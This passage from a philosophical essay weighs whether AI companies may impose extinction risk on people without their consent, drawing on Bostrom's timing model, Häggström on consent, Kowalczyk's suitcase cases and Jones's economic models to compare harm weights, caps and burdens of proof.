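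Hanna's second example limits what the company may do. It may switch off a model on its own servers, much as the doctor in Hospital may unplug a respirator, although it owes notice to patients who depend on the model. If it released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, thousands of people may have copies. The company should warn them, publish whatever defences it can and help to pay for the damage. But it may not crash a hospital's computers to delete a copy, even to stop its own release from killing somewhat more people than the crash would. A company that might need to recall a model therefore has a good reason not to release the weights.

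## What does the lack of consent add?

Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. His patient has advanced coronary artery disease and can expect to live several more months without an operation. The chance of dying on any one day is small, but it grows, and the daily risks add up. An operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. Bostrom thinks this describes humanity's position better than Russian roulette does, because the patient is still in danger without the operation, unlike someone who stops playing roulette.

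But surgeons need the patient's permission. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that requiring consent became the dominant approach in medicine during the twentieth century, replacing an older trust in the doctor's judgement. In medical research, the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Building superintelligence resembles research more than routine bypass surgery, since nobody has done it before.

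Bostrom could answer that he asks only whether the operation would be good for the patient, and he does say that his discussion implies no particular policy by itself. That answer is fair, since a cardiologist can tell a patient that surgery offers the better chance without claiming a right to operate. But anyone who uses the analogy to defend AI companies needs to show that the companies may impose the risk. The analogy counts against this, because a surgeon who operated on a competent patient without asking would do a serious wrong even if the operation went well.

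Consent matters because it can waive the right over one's own body that Quinn and Woollard defend. Without consent, the usual objection to imposing a risk still stands, so the lack of consent is probably not a separate wrong in addition to imposing the risk.

The lack of consent cannot replace the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm. Nobody has agreed to either superintelligence or a halt, and a cancer patient could complain about both. To explain why only the builders need permission, we have to say that people have a right not to be endangered but no equally strong right to be helped. For example, a doctor needs consent to operate but not to decline to operate. A government ban is a harder case because it stops willing doctors from treating willing patients.

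### Why everyone can't have a veto

A patient can refuse an operation. Drawing on a 2006 paper by Sven Ove Hansson, Häggström explains why it is hard to give people the same power over large engineering projects. If every affected person had a veto, practically no such project could go ahead. Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call anything less than a veto informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

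Even if superintelligence were so obviously good that each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing it, about 8,000 people would refuse. Roughly a quarter of the world's population is also under fifteen, and a baby can't consent to anything. Häggström accepts that requiring everybody's consent amounts to a blanket prohibition, which he thinks is probably asking too much.

Some opponents of AI may reply that it should be prohibited because it could kill everyone. That argument rests on the danger, and the veto doesn't strengthen it, because the veto would also have prohibited railways and the electricity grid.

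Hansson also objects that using informed consent outside the clinic limits the public to accepting or rejecting finished proposals. He wants people to help develop the alternatives. This seems right for AI, where a choice between building superintelligence soon and never building it leaves out most of what people might want, such as a slower schedule or systems that only do medical research. Bostrom's patient, too, would want to know whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

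### What a majority can authorise

Häggström's alternative is to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In his earlier paper on AI and consent, he writes that democratic consent would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who are well informed about it. He saw neither in August 2025. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that data centres had become prominent in major American races by October 2026. However, a vote about data centres does not show whether voters consent to a risk of extinction.

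Majorities already authorise some risks to people who vote against them, for example when they raise a speed limit. The people who lose such a vote can't complain that a few executives decided for them, because they had an equal say. They can also campaign to reverse the decision, unless it has already led to extinction.

But a vote does not waive the rights of the people who lose it. If sixty people vote to take a kidney from one of the other forty, a surgeon still may not remove it. Speed limits are different because the risk is small and everyone who uses the roads gets something in return. A referendum in favour of superintelligence would remove the serious objection that companies had made the decision without authority, but it would not by itself make a 10% risk of death acceptable to someone who voted no.

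It also matters who votes. An American election could at most authorise risks to Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. But it could stop American companies without anyone else's permission, although patients elsewhere might lose treatments as a result. Partly for this reason, Häggström asks for a worldwide majority, but no existing institution could hold the vote.

### What people would agree to

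Another substitute is hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Doctors rely on something like it in emergencies, when they may operate on an unconscious accident victim who would probably agree. But they must ask a patient who is awake, and they may not override a clear refusal on the grounds that a more sensible patient would have accepted.

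Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, considers a committed Jehovah's Witness who needs a risky but life-saving blood transfusion. He thinks that if giving the transfusion seems wrong, that is because losing control over one's own treatment is itself a harm. He would give the transfusion where that loss is slight, though many doctors would disagree. Even on his view, nobody can work out what is good for a person from survival rates alone.

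Most of the people whom AI might kill are awake and able to answer. Anyone who answers for them is predicting what they would agree to, and Bostrom cites evidence that such predictions go wrong. In a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have decided for them systematically underestimated their reluctance to give up time. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value extra life, which supports developing AI faster. But if people chosen to speak for a patient get this wrong, an AI company is unlikely to do better for eight billion strangers.

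Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to a thousand. He offers no survey, and many eighty-year-olds might accept. A supporter of AI could also reply that people who refuse are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls that paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects any that would risk everybody's life for their own good.

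Hypothetical consent has another weakness when it depends on ignorance. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine that two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine would leave both boys with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other would leave one boy with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each boy has an equal chance of full sight. The second medicine gives each boy an expected value of 0.825, so either boy's guardian, knowing only the odds, would choose it.

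Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the first medicine. She knows that one of the boys would do badly with the second, and that his guardian would object if he knew this. Because she cares about the worse-off child, she would prefer the first medicine whatever the facts turned out to be. The guardians may agree to the second medicine, but they don't know who will lose, so their agreement is weak evidence that she can justify the gamble to the loser.

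This applies to AI harms that fall on some people and spare others, such as fatal mistakes by medical software, but not to extinction. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument has no force when everybody's outcomes are perfectly correlated, because then Teresa can't tell in advance what she would prefer with full information. But they still hold that she should find out the facts if she can do so easily. Similarly, AI developers can't appeal to what people would accept in ignorance when they could learn much more about a system by running another test.

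People who have not been born can't give or refuse consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that this makes informed consent the wrong principle for judging heritable genetic changes. If he is right, the objection from consent applies only to people now alive, and anyone worried about future generations needs a different argument.

### Would the constraint harm the people it protects?

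If superintelligence would lower every person's total risk of an early death, a constraint meant to protect each person by forbidding its construction would leave everyone in more danger. This is a more serious challenge to the asymmetry than the claim that AI would save more lives overall, because nobody's total risk would be raised for someone else's benefit.

In Kowalczyk's main case, A, B and C are each trapped in a suitcase. A trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Somebody has shuffled the suitcases, so no one knows who is where. A bystander can topple the suitcase on the bridge, which would stop the trolley but kill the person inside. Toppling it would lower each person's chance of dying from two-thirds to one-third. Yet it would also mean killing one person to save two, which most deontologists would forbid if everyone could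 see who was on the bridge.

Robert Nozick defended constraints partly by arguing that a person sacrificed for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Kowalczyk points out that this reason seems not to apply when an act improves everyone's prospects. In one respect, building AI is even easier to defend than toppling the suitcase, because the developers would not be using anyone's death to save the others.

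Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that we should do what is expectedly best for everybody. He starts from the thought that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and adds that many acts towards individuals can make up a single act towards a group. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* describes a case of his that illustrates this. A second track runs beside the first, with its own trolley and three suitcases full of sand in matching positions. One button moves A's suitcase to the matching place on the second track, and makes the suitcase on the second bridge fall and stop the trolley there. This cuts A's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third and makes no difference to B or C. Two more buttons do the same for B and C.

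Pressing A's button looks like performing a good operation on an unconscious patient, and so does pressing each of the other two. But once someone has pressed all three, everybody is on the second track, and whoever is on the bridge falls and saves the other two. If each press was right, it is hard to see how toppling the suitcase in the original case could be wrong. By the same reasoning, if building AI amounts to a good operation on each of eight billion people, it should be a good thing to do to all of them.

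Kieran Setiya, in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* (2020), argues that it matters whether we know who will die, because our reasons not to kill depend partly on personal acquaintance. As Kowalczyk explains the view, the bystander may topple the suitcase when nobody knows who is in it, but doesn't have to, because it is hard to weigh a person's survival against their autonomy. Kowalczyk objects that the right answer wouldn't change if the suitcases held children too young to have autonomy. This objection seems good in his case, but it has less force in the case of AI, which would endanger billions of adults who have autonomy.

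Another reply is that "everyone gains" is ambiguous. Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to them. Referred to as "A", a person has a two-thirds chance of dying if the bystander does nothing. But one of A, B and C is "the person on the footbridge", who has no chance of dying if the bystander does nothing and will certainly die if the bystander acts. Kowalczyk isn't much troubled by this, partly because we could use objective probabilities, which don't depend on what anyone knows. But nobody has objective probabilities for superintelligence, so this response is less helpful there.

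Many deontologists would like to compromise by allowing the bystander to topple a closed suitcase but not an open one. Kowalczyk shows that this compromise can have a bad result. Suppose the lever is so rusty that the bystander must push it from noon until the trolley arrives at 1:15, and everyone will peek out of their suitcases by one o'clock. Pushing is in everybody's interest at noon, so the bystander starts. At one o'clock it is plainly against the interest of the person on the bridge, so the bystander stops. Two people die, as they would have if the bystander had never pushed, and the third suffers a mild trauma that benefits no one.

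Deontologists who would never topple the suitcase have a different problem with Hare's buttons. They seem to have to say that pressing one button is better than pressing none, two better than one, and three better than two, but that pressing none is better than pressing three. Kowalczyk concludes that we should move towards a more consequentialist morality. The rusty lever problem matters less, at least for extinction, because evidence that a system will kill everyone gives everyone the same reason to want the developers to stop.

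The most promising reply returns to the surgeon. Pressing A's button seems fine because A can't be consulted. If A shouts from inside the suitcase that he would rather take his chances, it is no longer obvious that anyone may press it, even though doing so would improve his chances. Hare's argument combines acts that are each permissible on their own, but operating on a patient who could have answered is not clearly permissible. Better prospects give the patient an excellent reason to agree, but having a reason to agree is not the same as agreeing.

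This reply has a limit, because nobody can collect everyone's agreement. If a few thousand refusals could block something that would clearly lower everybody's risk of death, including the refusers', the constraint would be very hard to defend as a protection for them. A moderate deontologist should probably concede that the constraint would be overridden in that case. But this helps AI companies only if everyone would in fact gain.

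### Gross risk and net risk

The gross risk from AI is the chance that AI kills a person. The net change is the difference between the person's total chance of dying with AI and without it. A heart operation can carry a 5% gross risk and still greatly lower the patient's total chance of dying.

Suppose that superintelligence has some chance of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise prevents every death for the next ten years. This lowers a person's risk of dying in that period only if the chance of extinction is smaller than the risk they already face. In a rich country, the chance of dying within ten years is very roughly 0.2% for a child of ten, 2% at forty, 12% at sixty and 60% at eighty. With a 10% chance of extinction, the eighty-year-old would be far safer with AI and the sixty-year-old slightly safer, but the child would be about fifty times as likely to die. If AI prevented only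 half of the other deaths, the sixty-year-old would be safer only if the chance of extinction were below about 6%.

These figures leave out disasters that haven't happened yet. If there were also a 5% chance that a war or pandemic would kill the child within ten years, and AI would certainly prevent it, then a chance of extinction of up to about 5% could be worth taking for her too. A longer period also makes AI look better, because almost everybody now alive will be dead in a hundred years without some medical revolution. Bostrom counts expected years of life and thinks success might bring centuries of good health, so on his measure even a child could gain despite a high risk of extinction. Someone who cares more about reaching forty than about reaching four hundred could reasonably reject that measure.

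Deontologists disagree about whether to look at gross or net risk. Unruh's test applies to the risk of each particular harm, so it counts against Kamm's ambulance even though the ambulance would lower everyone's net risk. Hare considers only each person's overall prospects. Surgery suggests that both matter. Because cutting someone open is dangerous, a surgeon needs permission however good the odds are, and the patient looks at the net change when deciding whether to give it. If AI developers can't ask everyone, a person's complaint is still weaker if they gain a lot on net, but it keeps its full strength if they lose on net.

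### Young and old, rich and poor

Bostrom accepts that the best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. Other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

So whether everyone gains from building superintelligence now depends on the alternative. Compared with never building it, building it now might improve nearly everyone's prospects on Bostrom's measure. Compared with building it more safely in ten years, building it now might worsen a child's prospects and improve her great-grandfather's. The second comparison is usually more relevant, because the people deciding can wait. Launching early would impose an extra risk on the child for her great-grandfather's benefit, while waiting would leave him with a risk he already has. The asymmetry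 between doing and allowing harm then applies much as it does between strangers, because it can't be set aside on the grounds that everyone gains.

Concern for family might soften the conflict. A grandmother may prefer a later date for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom notes that younger people also care about their parents and grandparents, and he thinks the two concerns roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this counts only concern for people alive today, whereas he also cares about future generations. Even if such concerns did cancel out on average, a grandmother who would refuse the gamble has not consented to it just because someone else's grandson would take it to save his own grandmother.

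Bostrom also argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier date. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he thinks they still have fewer years left than people in rich ones. That helps his case only if they get the treatments. He mentions that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but sets this aside. A farmer whose government couldn't afford the new medicine would face the same risk of extinction as a Californian but get much less in return.

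People also disagree about the odds, as Bostrom acknowledges. If a developer puts the risk at 2% and her neighbour puts it at 50%, her claim that the neighbour can expect to benefit relies on an estimate the neighbour rejects. A heart surgeon can often settle this kind of disagreement by describing how earlier operations went, but a developer of superintelligence has no earlier cases to describe.

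### What people say when pollsters ask

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September survey of Americans. According to Ortutay and Sanders, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same about promoting technological innovation. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

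These answers are not a refusal. "Too fast" can mean many things, and a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders was mostly worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still want superintelligence in twenty years. The opposite answers wouldn't have been consent either. Consenting means giving someone permission to do a particular thing, knowing roughly what it involves, and people who tell a pollster that the pace is about right aren't giving a company permission to risk their lives. A sample of Americans also can't give permission for anyone else.

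Polls are better evidence about hypothetical consent. A company that says the public would accept the risk if it were explained to them has to account for why most Americans already want AI development to go slower. It might be able to, since better information about the benefits could change people's views, but so could better information about the danger. Supporters of a permanent ban can't claim these majorities either, because the AP-NORC question was about pace, not about whether anyone should stop.

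## Does the asymmetry lead to worse expected outcomes?

Anyone who gives imposed deaths more weight than unprevented ones will sometimes choose the option that leads to more deaths. Suppose a risk-tolerance criterion counts each imposed death as three, and building an AI system would on average cause 100 million deaths and prevent 250 million. The imposed deaths count as 300 million, which is more than 250 million, so the criterion rules out building the system, and on average 150 million more people die. A smaller weight makes such cases rarer, but any weight above one allows some of them.

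In an online debate about Bostrom's work on the timing of superintelligence, one participant imagines dying of cancer because somebody blocked the cure, and refuses to call this a forgone benefit: "I still died. That's what matters to me". The objection is stronger if the stricter standard for imposed risk is a lasting policy, because people who live under it are more likely to die early than people whose government counts all deaths equally. Someone who doesn't know which danger they will face first has an obvious reason to prefer that all deaths count equally.

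How much the asymmetry worsens expected outcomes in the case of AI depends on how much good AI could do. In Bostrom's models, AI could do enough good to make even a terrible risk worth taking, at least for people alive now.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

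(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The cut-off is so high because the prize is so large. If success gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

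x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so 40 years corresponds to 2.5% a year. If life after the launch were both 20 years longer and twice as good, the cut-off would rise from 33% to 67%.

Since people could also launch later, Bostrom asks how long they should wait if safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also lowers a person's chance of survival by about two percentage points. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, and the best wait is only eight months. At this pace of research, the model implies launching once the risk falls to about 19%, however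 high it started.

Bostrom then adds three refinements cumulatively. He discounts future years by 3% a year, assumes that life after the launch would be twice as good, and gives extra years less value as lives get longer. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Version of the model | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
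|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And better lives after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And extra years worth less in longer lives | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In a more elaborate version, safety research goes fastest once the finished system exists, because researchers can study it directly. This favours moving quickly until that point, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, it is better to base the deployment date on their results than to fix it in advance.

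Bostrom doesn't claim that these results support any particular policy, but many readers have taken the paper as advocacy. Häggström, for example, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

### The debate over its premises

The simplified death rate of 2.5% makes waiting look much more harmful than it is. It would mean about 200 million deaths next year. The real number, at 170,000 a day, is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population, because most people alive today are decades from death. If we put 0.8% into Bostrom's formula, the best wait in the example with a 20% risk rises from eight months to about eleven years. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, which would shorten this wait a little. The 97% cut-off isn't affected, because it depends only on how long people can expect to live in total.

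Other critics object that the model leaves out things people care about. When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, the researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides the length and quality of their own lives, people care about their children being happy and the world not ending. Bostrom agreed, but replied that the paper does discuss concern for children, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had set aside. He also said that he doesn't regard the "person-affecting" view, on which only the interests of existing people count, as the whole truth about ethics. He explored its implications because it might be part of a more plausible view.

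Even slight concern for future generations greatly changes the results. Another participant reran the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example with a 20% risk, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. By then the risk would have fallen to about 6%, and they could still expect to live about a thousand more years.

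Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom answered that governments do spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He seems right, and the rerun shows that even a little concern for future people can make a large difference.

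The model may also leave out important possibilities. Its main results assume that nobody finds another way to slow ageing. Bostrom does model a steep fall in the death rate, which makes longer waits worthwhile, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. When critics raised this, he said that longevity research had progressed slowly so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. A participant called cousin_it worried about fates worse than death, such as a future in which a few powerful people control the AI and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's model doesn't include this danger, because it assumes that a launch either succeeds or kills people.

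The exchange most relevant to the asymmetry began with a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A critic pointed out that the simplest version of the model would then favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had shown only that life expectancy would rise, not that the risk was acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat a lottery that kills random people differently from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the numbers are the same.

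That reply relies on something like the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Bostrom can consistently use this distinction, since he never says that only outcomes matter. But an AI company does more than allow progress to continue, so the distinction that separates a launch from the lottery also counts against the company.

### Consequentialists who would wait

Bostrom himself explained why a consequentialist might accept an extremely long delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the cluster of galaxies around our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

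This argument favours safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of the opportunity that extinction would destroy. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years. Bostrom therefore concludes that a utilitarian who counts all future lives should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction, or of a similarly permanent disaster, by one percentage point. He already recognised in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, because people now alive might not survive a long delay.

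Utilitarians who count future people still have a reason not to wait forever, because humanity might destroy itself in some other way first. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1% a year, and safety research again removes a tenth of the AI risk each year. If they balance these two risks the way Bostrom's model balances AI risk against ordinary deaths, they would launch when the AI risk is down to about 1%, instead of 19%. Binder (2021) made a similar comparison in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

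In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) arrives at strict limits for a different reason: extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, six times what the average American consumes in a year.

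The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, doubling people's consumption does them the same amount of good however rich they already are. If using the AI carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, the best choice at this level of risk aversion is to use it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, the best choice is not to use the AI at all, even at a risk aversion of 1.

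In Jones's second model, all the danger comes at the moment people start using the AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In this model, with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. This is because additional consumption loses its value in a way that additional years of life don't. So a consequentialist can have a good reason to give some of the benefits lost in a halt more weight than others. The medicine that might save Barnett's relatives could justify a large risk, while the wider variety of products he hopes for would justify very little.

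Jones makes no distinction between doing and allowing harm. In his slides, Jones (2025) considers people who might die either of cancer or of AI, and writes, "Just total risk that matters". But he points out in the original paper that, in his model, a 10% chance of extinction counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would want stricter limits on the chance of extinction.

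In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also finds that, in most of the scenarios he considers, the danger to people now alive is enough to justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk.

Giving more weight to the future can make people accept more risk. When Jones nearly stops discounting the future and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer and the population would grow faster. But his model compares using AI only with never using it. If people could launch it more safely in a century, they would lose only the first century of those gains by waiting, and the argument for taking such a large risk would fail.

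### Two different reasons to be strict

People can demand very low risks from AI developers without thinking that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Caring about future generations, or seeing little value in making rich people richer, may be enough. These reasons are easy to confuse with the asymmetry because all three count against taking a 10% chance of extinction.

Suppose an asteroid and an AI project each have a 1% chance of killing everyone next year. Someone who cares only about how much is at stake would make the same effort to deflect the asteroid as to stop the project. But someone who accepts the asymmetry can demand a stronger justification from the developers than from a government that doesn't try to deflect the asteroid.

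Concern for future generations can also conflict with the asymmetry. Suppose humanity has an 8% chance of destroying itself this century without AI, and AI would remove that danger but carry a 5% risk of its own. Concern for future generations then favours building AI, but the asymmetry may still forbid it. In other cases only the asymmetry applies. A medical system whose errors kill 100 patients while its diagnoses save 110 doesn't threaten humanity's future, but some deontologists would still object to it.

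The consequentialist objection therefore doesn't apply to opponents of AI who appeal to future generations, because they think a halt has the better expected outcome. It applies only to the extra strictness that the asymmetry adds. Horror at the thought of extinction is also poor evidence for the asymmetry, since a consequentialist can share it.

### Could a firm rule lead to better outcomes?

One can also defend constraints indirectly by appealing to outcomes, as Alexander did when explaining the rule against assassination. A society may do better if its members follow a rule than if they calculate case by case. Omission bias, which makes people overrate the harm of acting, might then be a useful habit even though it also causes mistakes about vaccines.

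The defence is quite strong for AI, partly because developers have invested money, reputations and years of work in their systems, which gives them an interest in low estimates of the risk. Suppose a company launches when it believes the risk is down to 19%, as Bostrom's basic model implies in the example above, but its estimates are half the true risk, so the true risk at launch is 38%. Requiring the company to count imposed deaths double would roughly correct the error, even if an imposed death is no worse than any other.

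Unbiased developers might still take more risk than the public should want. Binder argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, because they have less reason to care about the long-term future. He therefore worries that spreading better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

The other problem is that a single developer's mistake can expose everyone to the risk. Suppose ten companies could each launch a system that is far too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe enough. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches is about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because whoever is most optimistic effectively decides for everyone. If one company is too cautious, however, the other nine can still provide the benefits.

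This gives consequentialists a reason to hold companies that impose risks to a stricter standard than companies that fail to reduce them. In practice, this rule might closely resemble the asymmetry. But we also have to consider what happens if the rule is wrong.

If AI were safe and would prevent half of all deaths, each unnecessary year of waiting would lead to about 31 million preventable deaths. A society can correct that mistake by ending the wait, but it could not recover from extinction. Bostrom, however, describes several ways a temporary pause might do lasting damage. It could become a permanent ban, especially if people fear an immediate danger so much more than a later one that they postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Computer hardware might also keep improving during the pause, making later AI progress more sudden and dangerous.

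A rule might also restrain mainly the companies that least need it. Suppose that eight of the ten companies are careful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly launching the dangerous system, while the other two are careless and each have a 50% chance. The chance that at least one company launches is about 89%. If the careful companies adopt a rule against launching and the careless ones ignore it, the chance only falls to 75%. The rule works much better if it binds everyone, but Bostrom warns that tight worldwide enforcement could lead towards totalitarianism.

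Regulators, like developers, have a motive to misjudge the risk. An official who approves a disastrous system can expect public anger, while few people will know which patients died because an official delayed a cure. Regulators may therefore overestimate the risk, and the indirect defence gives us a reason to distrust their case-by-case judgements too.

The rule with the best outcomes is probably more complex than "never impose a grave risk". It might require developers to accept independent evaluators' estimate of the risk, and to wait until the system has passed tests that everyone agreed on beforehand. Such a rule would fix who decides but still let the decision depend on evidence. Bostrom thinks regulation that permits deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, although it could be hard to write sufficiently precise criteria.

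Deontologists can welcome this defence, but it doesn't justify the asymmetry in every case where many of them would apply it. If an unbiased body had excellent evidence that a launch would save more people than it killed, there would be little reason to distrust its calculation. A consequentialist would then say that the body should go ahead, while many deontologists would say that it still needed a stronger justification.

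### The deontologist's answer

Deontologists can admit that the asymmetry sometimes leads to worse expected outcomes. People who think the mountain rescuer mustn't push the boulder onto the trapped man already know that one more person will die if he doesn't. To show that he must push it, a consequentialist needs the further premise that people always ought to produce the best outcome, which deontologists deny.

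The premise that only average life expectancy matters implies that it would be right to kill 97% of people for the benefit of the other 3%. A consequentialist can avoid this by caring about equality or future generations, but neither concern explains why it is wrong to kill a few people to save slightly more.

The deontologist's answer is weakest when the risk is small and the benefits are large and nearly certain. Suppose a ten-year halt would remove a 0.1% risk of extinction, but AI would otherwise have prevented half of all deaths during those years. The risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths, while the halt would allow about 310 million. Someone who ruled out building AI in this case would have to count each imposed death as nearly 40 unprevented ones. The rescuer's case doesn't support such a ratio, since the trapped man's death would save only two people. A moderate deontologist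 should accept that the constraint is outweighed here, particularly as most of the people it protects would also be safer without it.

A more modest weight would count each imposed death three times. On the same assumptions, someone who used this weight would favour the halt if the risk were above about 1.3%, while someone who counted all deaths equally would favour it only if the risk were above about 3.9%. They would disagree only if the risk were between those two figures, which is a small part of the range that AI experts defend. But if the risk were just above 1.3%, following the stricter rule would lead to about 200 million more deaths on average, and a deontologist who defends that weight has to be willing to accept this.

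## How can the asymmetry be written into a risk-tolerance criterion?

The most direct way to write the asymmetry into a criterion is to multiply imposed harm by a number, called a harm weight, before comparing it with forgone benefit. There are at least three other ways. Under a fixed cap, nobody may impose more than a certain risk, whatever the benefits. A yielding cap may be exceeded when the benefits are large enough, as moderate deontologists think constraints may be. Under a burden of proof, people who apply the criterion use the highest credible estimate of the imposed risk and the lowest credible estimate of the benefit, unless developers produce evidence for more favorable estimates.

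The choice between these forms can change whether a project is judged acceptable. Suppose the best estimates are that an AI system has a 2% chance of killing everyone and would remove a 10% chance of extinction from other causes. Credible estimates range from 0.5% to 8% for the imposed risk and from 4% to 20% for the risk removed.

| Form | Example of a rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm weight | Count the imposed risk three times | Build, because 6% is less than 10% |
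| Fixed cap | Impose no risk above 1% | Don't build |
| Yielding cap | Impose no risk above 1% unless AI removes at least four times as much | Build, because 10% is five times 2% |
| Burden of proof | Compare the highest imposed risk with the lowest risk removed | Don't build, because 8% is more than 4% |

A criterion can combine these forms, and sometimes must. For example, a cap is of little use until someone decides whose estimate of the risk has to stay under it.

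### How strict is a harm weight?

In the simplest of Bostrom's models, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. A successful launch therefore gains each person 1,360 years, and a failed one costs each person 40. If x is the chance of failure and w is the harm weight, a launch passes when

(1 − x) × 1,360 > w × x × 40,

that is, when x is below 1,360/(1,360 + 40w). The weight applies to the 40 years because people would have had them without the developers' help, and Kamm thinks victims have their strongest claim on what they would have had anyway. If success would bring only 20 extra years, 20 replaces 1,360 in the formula. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction in both cases.

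| Harm weight | Success brings 1,360 extra years | Success brings 20 extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.05% |

A harm weight alone still permits large risks when the promised benefit is huge. Someone who thinks that taking a year of life from a person is a hundred times as bad as failing to give them one would still accept a one-in-four chance that everybody dies. Lowering that limit to 1% would require a weight of about 3,400, but if the gain were 20 years, a weight of 50 would be enough. So two people who agree on the weight can still disagree about AI because they expect different gains from medicine, and a developer who has to satisfy a harm weight has a good reason to promise large benefits.

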